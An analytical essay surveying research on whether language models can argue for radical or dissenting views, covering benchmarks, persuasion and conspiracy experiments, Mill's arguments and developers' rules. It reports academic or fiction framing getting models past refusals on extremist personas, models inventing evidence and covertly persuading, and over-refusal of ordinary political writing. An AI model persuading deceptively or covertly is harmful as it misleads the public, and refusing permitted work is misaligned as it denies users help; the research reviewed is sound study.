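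Models also tended to count reworded opinions as new ones. Of the 34 mixed passages that every model misjudged, 20 began by conceding a point to one side before arguing for the other. This is a reason to be cautious about using models to grade essays, since good advocates sometimes write this way. The models Nie and colleagues tested are now old, however, and none of the tasks required them to write an argument.

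Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, come closer to writing. They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on the three main theories in academic ethics: consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A model saw the premises and had to supply the conclusion, or saw the conclusion and had to supply the premises. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's claims that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct claims that the model gives):

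$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51, partly because the instructions asked for all the conclusions that the premises supported, while the answer key usually had one. A model that listed four conclusions, including the right one, would have a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.4. When the researchers told five newer models how many premises to give, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on those questions, and the others they report improved similarly. With the best format for each model, all five reached 0.65–0.68, but that range is optimistic because the researchers picked the formats after seeing the results. Using one fixed set of instructions for every model raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58.

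Kierans and colleagues also checked whether models held back on theories that their training discourages. They read Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning and found no sign of refusal, even on material such as the egoist objection to virtue ethics. Removing the source text barely hurt the models' performance and often improved it, which suggests that they already knew these arguments. This is encouraging for standard philosophical positions but much weaker evidence about minority ones, because a model has probably read many summaries of deontology and far fewer of antinatalism. The test also has no human baseline, and a single model, Qwen3.7-Max, drafted the whole answer key, so any argument that Qwen tends to overlook would be missing from the test.

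### Speaking as a partisan or an extremist

Role-play comes closer to the ideological Turing test, because the model has to speak as someone who holds the view. In *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026) told seven models to act as a left-wing or right-wing person. They compared two of the models with versions fine-tuned on partisan social media posts.

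Korver and colleagues found that role-playing instructions and fine-tuning both moved models' answers on political questionnaires in the intended direction. The role-playing models generally stayed to the left of their fine-tuned counterparts, whichever side they were playing, so their default lean seems to have persisted despite the instructions. Larger models adopted their roles more fully but also became more hostile. The left-wing version of Gemma 3 was on average 4.3 points more toxic, on a ten-point scale, about conservative politicians than about liberal ones. This may be an accurate imitation of angry partisans or an opponent's caricature of them. Only partisans could settle this, and the researchers did not ask any to judge whether the texts sounded authentic.

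Fine-tuning also made some models worse at logic questions. The right-wing version of Mistral answered 27% of them correctly, down from 51% before fine-tuning. Korver and colleagues blame the quality of the posts. The drop does not show that right-wing views weaken a model's logic, because the right-wing version of Llama scored almost as well as before fine-tuning, while the left-wing version of Llama fell from 61% to 51%.

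They also had 192 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, read arguments about abortion regulation, universal healthcare and a carbon tax. Right-wing arguments from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4, changed Democrats' opinions more than Republicans'. One would expect this from arguments that make a strong case to opponents but that supporters would not recognise as their own. The difference could also be due to chance, since each model's arguments for one side got only about 16 readings from each party. Republicans who already agreed with the arguments also had less room to change their opinions.

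Voicing a villain or an extremist is a harder test, because a convincing portrayal can't keep apologising for the character's views. In tests on violent extremism, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to voice an extremist persona when the request was presented as an academic or historical exercise. It had seen a similar weakness in Claude Opus 5 when requests were presented as fiction or role-play. The company lists this as something to fix. A recruiter for a violent movement could exploit this ability, but novelists and historians need it too, and a safety test that counts every such persona as a failure will push developers to train it away. Anthropic does not report how often the behaviour occurred or assess how convincing the personas were.

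Kanke's *DeflectBench* measured how framing affects refusals more precisely, though for deliberately bad arguments. Kanke asked four leading models to respond to 80 claims, ranging from uncontroversial to highly controversial, with personal attacks, red herrings and whataboutism (answering a criticism by pointing to someone else's faults). Across nearly 24,000 responses, the refusal rate varied by only 11 percentage points across claims, but changing the framing of the request could move a single model's rate by almost 100 points. When the prompt presented the task as debate coaching, all four models almost never refused.

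Under that framing, the models typically named the trick in the same response that used it. This may be ideal for a student of rhetoric, but it would fail an ideological Turing test, as would the essay against private property with a rebuttal in every paragraph. Kanke's result also means that a study that asks for a radical essay in only one way may be measuring the effect of its prompt. The result does not show that content never matters, since the 80 claims were targets for fallacies, not radical positions to defend.

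### Comparing the same model before and after tuning

None of these tests compares a base model's arguments with those of its tuned version, so they can't show whether tuning made the arguments worse. Korver and colleagues use "base" to mean an ordinary chatbot with no political instructions, and they left those models out of the persuasion test because an argument has to take a side. The one-sided training experiments described earlier compared written answers before and after training, but they measured how far each answer leaned towards a view rather than how well it argued for that view.

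The missing experiment is feasible with Olmo 3, because its developers have published the base model and the training data. A researcher could run the post-training twice, once as published and once with ordinary examples in place of the safety examples, and compare both resulting models with the base model. The positions tested should include radical ones, such as hereditary monarchy, the abolition of private property and antinatalism, along with mainstream ones for comparison.

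The base model is harder to test fairly because it only continues text. The researcher could prompt it with the opening of an anthology, made up of two complete essays by committed authors on unrelated subjects, then the title and first sentence of a third essay arguing for monarchy. The tuned models should get both this prompt and a plain request, because otherwise a difference between prompts could look like a difference in ability. Each model should write perhaps fifty essays per position. The best few would indicate what it can write, and a random few what a user would normally get. The researcher would also have to search the training data for copied passages, because the base model may reproduce a real monarchist pamphlet, which monarchists would naturally accept.

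Two groups would then read the essays without knowing their source. Informed readers with no commitment to the position would rate the strength of the case. Adherents would read the same essays mixed with others by adherents and imitations by human opponents, and say which ones a fellow adherent had written. Finding enough monarchists may be hard, and because they disagree among themselves, the researcher would have to specify which kind is judging.

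Tests need to compare positions as well as models. Suppose monarchists accept 20% of the base model's essays for monarchy and 30% of the ordinary tuned model's, while supporters of parliament accept 20% of the base model's essays for parliament and 60% of the tuned model's. Tuning would have improved the model's advocacy of both positions but opened a 30-point gap between them. If a version trained without safety examples scored 50% for monarchy and 60% for parliament, its gap would be 10 points. The safety examples would then account for about 20 of the original 30 points, and the rest of post-training for the other 10.

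## Studies with people: the effects of uniform text and of persuasive text

If millions of people write with models that keep suggesting the same few points, their essays, and perhaps their opinions, could become more alike. But a model that can produce a good argument for any position could persuade people of false or dangerous beliefs. Developers who try to reduce one of these risks may increase the other, so the size of each effect matters.

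### Writing with a model

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) is the closest thing to a direct test of tuning with people, though the models it used are now long out of date. Padmakumar and He hired 38 freelance writers to write short argumentative essays on questions such as which things students learn at school matter most. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with suggestions from OpenAI's base model davinci, and one with suggestions from the tuned text-davinci-003, which produced 100 essays per condition. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either model, and each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

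Padmakumar and He had another model reduce each essay to a list of key points, then measured how much the lists overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays written without a model, 0.158 with davinci and 0.166 with text-davinci-003, the tuned model. Only the tuned model's increase, about 8%, was statistically significant. By one count, 94% of the points in the unaided essays were distinct, compared with 93% with davinci and 88% with text-davinci-003.

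The extra similarity came from the text the model contributed. The passages that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so there is no sign that the writers had begun to think alike. However, they each wrote only about eight short essays on average, which would hardly be enough to cause that. The experiment also can't separate the effect of safety tuning from that of the rest of post-training. Text-davinci-003 was the newer product, so the two models may have differed in more than their tuning.

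Later experiments found similar effects but had no base model for comparison, so they don't show whether tuning was responsible. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave some short-story writers access to ideas from a language model. Readers found these stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative, but the stories were also more alike. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, Anderson and colleagues found in 2024 that people who brainstormed with a language model felt more productive, but their ideas became more alike as a group.

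The same study summarises Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left its core content the same. That would be a mild form of narrowing, since an anarchist pamphlet rewritten in blander prose would still argue for anarchism. In a review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), Sourati and colleagues raise the larger possibility that models also narrow people's perspectives and reasoning. *The convergence paradox* gives a reason for caution about that inference, because collective diversity is measured across a set of texts and can fall without any single author thinking more narrowly.

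*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes an experiment in which AI suggestions made writing more uniform by pulling it towards Western norms. Indian writers who used the suggestions described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. This result is more relevant to dissent than an average similarity score, which combines these writers with those whose perspective is already close to the model's and who lose little by accepting its suggestions.

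Using more than one model may keep people's ideas from converging. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), 247 people wrote a creative and an argumentative essay. Help from one model made their ideas more alike, but help from two did not. The study had lost about 41% of the 419 people it recruited, probably in part because many respondents were automated, so the result needs repeating. It is also a little surprising, given how similar different companies' models are. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research in which style converged even across companies.

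A model can also widen a discussion if someone designs it to. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot in online groups of four or five people. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot introduced arguments that nobody had mentioned. Groups with the bot covered a broader range of arguments, even when they knew it was an AI. The bot had explicit instructions to look for missing arguments, which an ordinary writing assistant does not have.

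### Assistants that favour one side

In Padmakumar and He's experiment, the writers' own passages stayed varied, but the models had no instruction to take a side. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers to a survey afterwards.

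*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, March 2026) extended this to more political subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for felons. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, even when they didn't accept its text. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* gives the shift as about half a point on a five-point scale. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments making the same kind of case, and that warning people about bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

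A model whose default has narrowed to one view would behave somewhat like these assistants, even if nobody intended it. But the researchers made their assistants one-sided on purpose, and many default answers from ordinary models are balanced overviews. The surveys also came straight after a single writing task. Average opinion can also shift without a loss of variety. If everyone moved half a point towards the same side, opinions would be about as spread out as before.

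### What makes a model persuasive

Most of the evidence for the opposite worry comes from survey experiments in which researchers tell a model to change someone's mind. The largest set, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the model moved opinion 9.4 points towards the side it argued for, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation.

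The most effective strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Personal information about the user added less than half a point on average, and ten times as much training computation added about 1.6 points. Post-training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. The same stage that can narrow a model's default answers can therefore also make it more persuasive.

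The researchers also trained a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies. This added 2.3 points for open models with simple conversational training, but only about 0.6 for the companies' own finished models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest the finished models' replies may have been too alike for the choice to matter much.

Automated checks rated 81% of the models' roughly 467,000 factual claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points and about 30% of claims were inaccurate. False claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since one model told to fabricate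 information made slightly more of them but was no more persuasive. Models that make more claims seem to persuade more people and also make more mistakes.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Models moved opinion by 13.9 points and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters later received extra coaching. The model's advantage over them disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, which again suggests that the advantage came from the volume of information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

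If models can out-argue experts, a model's refusal to argue for a position puts the people who hold it at a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could favor one side of a public argument by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They add that cheap advocacy could help small charities and grassroots activists against richer opponents. A dissenting group would get that help only if the model would argue its case.

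### How long the effects last, and whether people act

In the first set of experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The later study followed people for five to ten months after a single conversation, by which time the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

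Agreement in a survey may also be a poor guide to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, in which models tried to get people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the methods that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Facts and evidence worked relatively well on attitudes and least well on signing, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause. A chatbot that writes for a radical movement might therefore do more to mobilise the movement's supporters than to convert anyone else, although signing a petition is much easier than most political action.

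### Arguing for conspiracy theories

The most direct test of whether models can spread false beliefs is a series of four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for or against it. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, except in the version that required truthful arguments. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100, towards the side the model was told to argue.

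| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them, and its ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. People who heard the case for a theory also rated the model's arguments as stronger than did people who heard the case against it.

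When the researchers asked a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, to raise belief in the theory, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Greene and Shapiro treated the same kind of side-switching as a soft form of moderation in their audit. Here it seems mostly beneficial, because an automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false and only 2% as true. But the theories also included the claim that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which is still disputed. A model that will argue only for what it rates as true will sometimes refuse to argue for a dissenting claim that later turns out to be right.

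Instructing the model to be truthful still gave the most promising result for anyone who wants models to argue for radical views. It cut the effect of arguing for conspiracy theories by about two thirds and left the effect of arguing against them roughly unchanged. A case for abolishing private property or restoring a monarchy rests largely on values, so a rule against false claims need not weaken it much. The rule is not a complete safeguard, because a model can mislead with true facts. Even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 11 or 12 points in the first two experiments and by 5 in the one with the truthfulness rule.

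The changes in belief were easy to reverse. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting point. For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard the case for a theory got this correction immediately, so the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. People were also reluctant to repeat what they had come to believe. The share who would publicly post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after a model argued against it. After a model argued for it, the share rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, just short of statistical significance, and did not clearly rise with Gemini.

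All of these people started out unsure, with a belief between 25 and 75. The results may not apply to people who find a theory absurd or are already committed to it.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In survey experiments, researchers pay people to have a persuasive conversation, so one is certain to take place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states four weeks to get used to it, and randomly divided them into groups for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

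Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned.

Part of the gap comes from timing, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately after it. But even among people whose chats had presented an opportunity for the covert message in the last 24 hours, its effect was only 0.099. A passing remark is evidently much weaker than a sustained argument. People still noticed it, rating the chatbot as slightly more biased and being less willing to recommend it.

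This is good evidence that a company would struggle to shift opinion on one issue in secret, at least by changing only a chatbot's instructions. It is less reassuring about narrow defaults, because the chatbot in the experiment added arguments, which people could notice and resist. If a model never mentions common ownership of land, its users can't easily tell that the view is missing. None of these experiments measured the effect of leaving a view out.

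The longest exposure in any of these experiments was eight weeks, while the effects that critics fear most would take years to develop. Randomized experiments on individuals also can't easily detect those effects. If half the population drafts its letters, essays and news articles with the same system, the other half still reads them, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Studies of large bodies of text can track such changes over time, but it is hard to separate the effect of models from other causes.

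### Exposure to well-argued radical views

None of these experiments measured how readers are affected when a model makes the strongest case for a radical position. Most of the 707 issues in the largest set came from opinion poll topics and from liberal and conservative positions that GPT-4o wrote on standard policy areas, and the researchers removed any they considered irrelevant or inappropriate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a small model trained to persuade could help people promote radical ideologies, but their selection process probably excluded such positions.

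A few experiments come close to the question. One of the petition causes was nuclear disarmament, which goes against the policy of successive British governments. Basic income would be a large reform, but Velez and colleagues chose it partly because it appeals to people in both parties. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment with spoken conversations in which 616 people in the UK took part. Some models maintained that feminism had gone too far and others that it had not gone far enough, but neither position calls for replacing a basic institution.

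The nearest case in ethics is probably *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), which used two dilemmas. In the first, a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. After reading a model's argument against their own answer, 32% of participants reversed their judgement in the first dilemma and 37% in the second. Anyone who had refused to push would have read an argument for an act that most people condemn. But the experiment did not compare the model's arguments with arguments written by people, and changing an answer about an imaginary trolley is much easier than giving up a political conviction.

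It is hard to guess from this how people would respond to a good radical argument. In the largest set of experiments, people who began by disagreeing moved further than average, by 15.2 points, and many people begin by disagreeing with a radical view. But they may also reject it more firmly than they reject an unwelcome tax policy. Persuasion experiments that record only agreement would also miss other effects worth measuring. Someone who reads an excellent case for abolishing private property might remain opposed, but become able to state the case in terms a socialist would accept, or find a better objection to it.

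## Where the line should be: arguments about dissent, harm and developers' rules

John Stuart Mill would have counted that last effect as reason enough to let people read the case. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that someone who knows only their own side of a question understands little even of that. Its second chapter remains the best-known defence of hearing dissent, but Mill wrote it against governments and neighbours who punished people for their opinions. A chatbot that declines to write an essay punishes nobody, though chatbots also help hundreds of millions of people with their letters and school essays, a reach into everyday writing that no censor of Mill's time had.

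### Mill's grounds

Mill's first argument for free expression is that the silenced opinion may be true, so anyone who silences it assumes their own infallibility. He considered the objection that people have to act on their best judgement, and answered that we may treat a view as true because it has survived every attempt to refute it, but not in order to prevent such attempts. This distinction separates a chatbot's default answers from its refusals. A model that recommends a land tax when someone asks about housing applies a judgement, whoever made it. A model that refuses to write the case for common ownership removes a chance to test that judgement. The loss is slight if the user can write the case alone, but it grows as more people rely on the same few models.

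His second ground is that a mistaken opinion may still contain part of the truth. A balanced overview lets the reader combine such parts fairly well. But Mill added that if either of two opinions deserves special encouragement, it is the one in the minority at the time. Developers tend to do the reverse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models' behaviour, directs models to give the strongest arguments for each significant position, with attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. If a 500-word answer followed the shares of opinion in the earlier example about land, the view that nobody should own it would get ten words.

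The other two grounds apply even if the dissenter is completely wrong. Mill thought that without serious opposition, people hold a true belief as a prejudice and eventually forget what it means. He regretted that nobody had found a modern replacement for Socratic dialogue, which forced people to face the difficulties in their own opinions. A chatbot that argues hard for monarchy when asked could be that replacement. But Mill also wanted people to hear arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest. A model can at best imitate this, so it matters whether real monarchists would accept the imitation.

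Mill's argument therefore supports good advocacy on request more than any particular mix of default answers. He also assumed that a debate has many authors. If one system wrote both sides of most arguments, its blind spots could appear on both sides, and readers would have no opponent to point them out.

### Would an earlier model have argued for abolition?

If a London company in the 1780s had trained a model on everything in print and tuned it to the judgements of respectable raters, its default answers would probably have treated slavery as necessary to trade. Abolition was rare in print and unpopular with such raters, and according to the theory of preference training, a view that is both rare and unpopular almost disappears. Today OpenAI tells its models to state clearly that slavery is wrong, as an exception to their usual neutrality on moral questions. The 1780s company could also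 have kept a list of settled questions, with different answers. Some answers on our own list are probably wrong, and we don't know which ones.

An obvious weakness of arguing from past dissenters is that we remember the ones who turned out to be right. Eugenics was also a reform movement in the early twentieth century, and many of its supporters considered their opponents backward. But the argument only requires that some minority views are right and that nobody can reliably identify them in advance. This is a good reason to keep models able to argue well for many views, but a much weaker reason to promote those views in default answers, because doing so would also promote mistaken movements like eugenics.

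Defenders of slavery could have used the same model, and they had more money. The real abolitionists also managed without one, but so did their opponents.

Abolition is a more awkward example for rules about violence. In 1829 David Walker, a free Black writer in Boston, published an *Appeal* that defended violent resistance by enslaved people, and Georgia responded by making it a capital crime to circulate such writing. A modern rule against endorsing violence might well have stopped a model from helping Walker, but a rule against demeaning people because of their race would have stopped it from writing much of the mainstream defence of slavery. So whether safety rules would have helped or hindered abolition depends on which rules the company chose.

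### Disagreement as information

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) is about how developers build models, a stage that comes before the models write anything. It uses the term "perspectival homogenization" for cases where a step in development unjustifiably excludes or weakens relevant disagreement. Majority voting among raters can exclude disagreement, averaging can weaken it, and the choice of raters can do either before anyone votes.

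Suppose 60% of potential raters consider an essay advocating monarchy harmful and 40% consider it acceptable. A majority vote among five randomly chosen raters will label the essay harmful about 68% of the time. With 101 raters, this rises to about 98%. The larger panel gives a more consistent label but removes the minority's view more completely. If the developer keeps only the final label, nobody who later uses the data can tell that the raters disagreed.

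Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that this is not only unfair but also loses knowledge. They cite systems that wrongly flagged African American English as toxic, or failed to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech. In such cases, the outvoted raters may be the ones who understand the text best. They also argue that developers should deal with disagreement at each step, because a labelling team controls how it counts votes but has little control over the finished model. They suggest, among other things, collecting raters' reasons as well as their verdicts. The reasons would show, as votes alone can't, whether an outvoted rater was careless or principled.

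Most of the difficulty is in deciding which disagreement is "relevant". Fazelpour and Fleisher value disagreement mainly because it can improve what a group knows, and they don't think all of it is useful. An evicted tenant may well know something about land ownership that other raters don't, while a monarchist might have only an unusual theory of government. The framework therefore protects some dissenters better than others, and someone still has to decide whose disagreement counts.

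Rios-Sialer argues that homogenisation should be a central concern of AI safety, because rare outputs often carry the most information, rare events can have the largest consequences, and rare perspectives often come from people whom the historical record already neglects. If models offer too little variety for long enough, people may find it harder to imagine alternatives and gradually lose influence over their own culture. On this view, a safety team that narrows a model's outputs reduces one safety risk but increases another.

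That framing of the trade-off seems right, but the evidence for the largest risks is thin. Rios-Sialer partly relies on a comparison with social networks, whose recommendation systems can standardise discussion and have in some cases contributed to violence and even genocide. But those networks also spread hatred of minorities, so the comparison supports limits at least as much as variety. The long-term effects of uniform chatbots are also unmeasured. Rios-Sialer accepts that diversity means little until the people affected specify which differences matter. For example, a community could reasonably want more varied accounts of family life without wanting more arguments for dictatorship.

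### The case for limits, with replies

A chatbot lets one pamphleteer produce a thousand versions overnight and post them under a thousand names. This is a serious concern, given that model-written arguments have outperformed those of trained debaters in experiments. But a student and a propagandist can send the same request, so a refusal stops both. They differ in how many requests they send and what they do with the text. For this reason, OpenAI already deals with spam and scams mainly outside the model, and it could do the same with propaganda. Developers who publish their models' weights can't, because they have no accounts to monitor. This gives them a stronger reason to build limits into the model, though users can often remove those limits with further training.

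Limits can also protect the people a text is about. Someone who writes an essay in favour of expelling a religious minority risks little, but members of that minority have to live among its readers. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that such material damages people's assurance that others accept them as equal members of society. However, almost every radical proposal would leave someone worse off. Abolishing private property would take land from its owners, just as abolishing slavery took from slaveholders what the law called their property. If any such loss justified a refusal, a model could argue for almost no reforms. Waldron's argument is narrower because it protects people's standing, not their wealth or the reputation of their beliefs. It would rule out an essay in favour of putting Christians in camps, one of OpenAI's own examples of a request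 to refuse, but allow an essay against landlords. Outlawing a religion remains a hard case because it attacks both a belief and the standing of those who hold it.

Equal treatment can mislead when the evidence is mostly on one side. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that about half of a sample of articles in leading US newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural explanations of global warming, long after most climate scientists had stopped doing so. Mill would have accepted part of this objection, since he exempted mathematics because all the argument there is on one side. But the objection applies to claims of fact, such as whether monarchies borrow less than republics. Evidence can't show whether anyone has a right to rule by birth. Someone who requests a one-sided essay also knows that it is one-sided, although later readers may not. The objection is therefore a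 better reason to keep false claims out of the essay than to refuse to write it. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, an instruction to be truthful kept out many false claims.

The last argument is that dissent remains available in libraries, on websites and from other chatbots. Mill thought it a comfortable falsehood that truth always survives persecution, but one company's refusal is much milder than persecution. The argument is fairly strong for open refusals, because a student whom Claude turns away can ask Mistral's model, which refuses far less often. It is weak for default answers, because people don't look for a view they have never heard of. It also depends on people continuing to read things that chatbots did not write.

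### What neutrality could mean

Many of these disputes would be easier if developers could make models neutral. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025), of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, explains why the most obvious definition fails. Under that definition, a neutral model never changes anyone's political opinions. A developer could have people talk to the model, record how their voting intentions changed, and train the model until the change was zero. Stray argues that the resulting model would try to stop people from changing their minds. It might hide important facts or lie, because the training would treat a change caused by a good argument the same as one caused by a trick.

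This follows if the training penalises every change in every person. If it penalises only the average change, a model could also avoid the penalty by pushing equal numbers of people in opposite directions, regardless of the arguments' merits. That would be no more neutral, so Stray's conclusion still holds, but for a different reason.

Stray proposes "maximum equal approval" instead. People on each side of a dispute read an answer and report whether it fairly represents their view, among others. They don't have to agree with the answer. If A₁(y) and A₂(y) are the shares of the two sides that approve of answer y, the best answer solves

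$$\max_y\ a \quad \text{such that} \quad A_1(y)=A_2(y)=a$$

An answer that satisfies 80% of one side and 30% of the other fails the condition. Answers that satisfy 20% or 55% of each side both meet it, and the 55% answer is better. Read strictly, the formula also ranks an answer that satisfies 50% of each side above one that satisfies 70% and 65%, although both sides like the second answer more. Stray elsewhere describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which would favour the second answer and seems the better rule. On bitter disputes, the best answer might satisfy only a fifth of each side, since partisans tend to see bias even in careful reporting.

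The method can help minorities because a small group's approval counts as much as a large one's, but a group has to qualify first. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. Monarchists would rarely qualify in a republic. Stray partly allows for this by taking context into account. A model should normally just say that the earth is round, but it should include the best arguments for a flat earth if the user believes in one. Monarchists would then see their view fairly represented, but the model would still not introduce it to people who had never considered it.

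Stray also rejects the idea that rival chatbots with different politics would solve the problem. People would tend to choose a chatbot that agreed with them, and each company would still have to decide how its own model should answer thousands of unforeseen questions. Maximum equal approval is a rule for those default answers. It gives little guidance on a deliberately one-sided essay, because opponents would say the essay leaves them out.

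### The rules in force

OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. No user or outside developer can override a "root" rule, such as the ban on content that praises, endorses or aids extremist agendas that promote violence. Models should be balanced on contested questions by default, but users can ask for an argument from any point on the spectrum. OpenAI says models should accept a request to defend Stalin's leadership, for example. It also tells models not to avoid a subject just because it is controversial, arguing that a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". This instruction is close to Mill's position, but it is a "guideline", the easiest kind of rule to override.

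These rules are from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers, false premises and clarity about what models can do. None concerns political or extremist content. In a public consultation, OpenAI found that people agreed with its rules' ranking of answers about 80% of the time, and political content was among the areas where they disagreed. The company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the rules. GPT-5.2's refusals to write ordinary political criticism, described earlier, are probably an example.

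Anthropic relies more on judgement. It published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it directly in training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, describes the document as favouring principles over rigid rules, apart from a few hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Anthropic uses the constitution to ask Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, and to warn against false balance where the evidence is clear. It also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best policy for all of them. This directly addresses the problem of scale, but two careful people could apply it to the same request and reach different answers.

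Anthropic's earlier statements on politics conflict with one another. In its 2025 post on political bias, Anthropic wanted Claude to give the best case for "most viewpoints" on request, but did not say which ones it excluded. The same post lists a trait, used in training since early 2024, under which Claude does not produce rhetoric that could "unduly" alter political views or serve as propaganda. A good essay for a radical view could do both. Under another trait, Claude should not push people to challenge their perspectives, though Mill would have thought doing so one of the most useful things it could do. Businesses that build products on Claude can set different standards within Anthropic's usage policy.

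The US government has set neutrality rules for the language models it buys, but not for public chatbots. President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so its account of neutrality starts with a dispute in which the government has taken a side. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into contracts and to obtain basic documentation, such as a usage policy and a way for users to report bad answers. The order could still affect the public if companies find it cheaper to train one model for everybody.

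China's rules cover services offered to the public. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers must uphold socialist values, as mentioned earlier, and must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Security requirements issued in 2024, which became a national standard the following year, also require a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The regulators evidently want models to discuss politics in the approved way, since the second set includes questions about China's political system and history and a provider can't comply by refusing everything sensitive.

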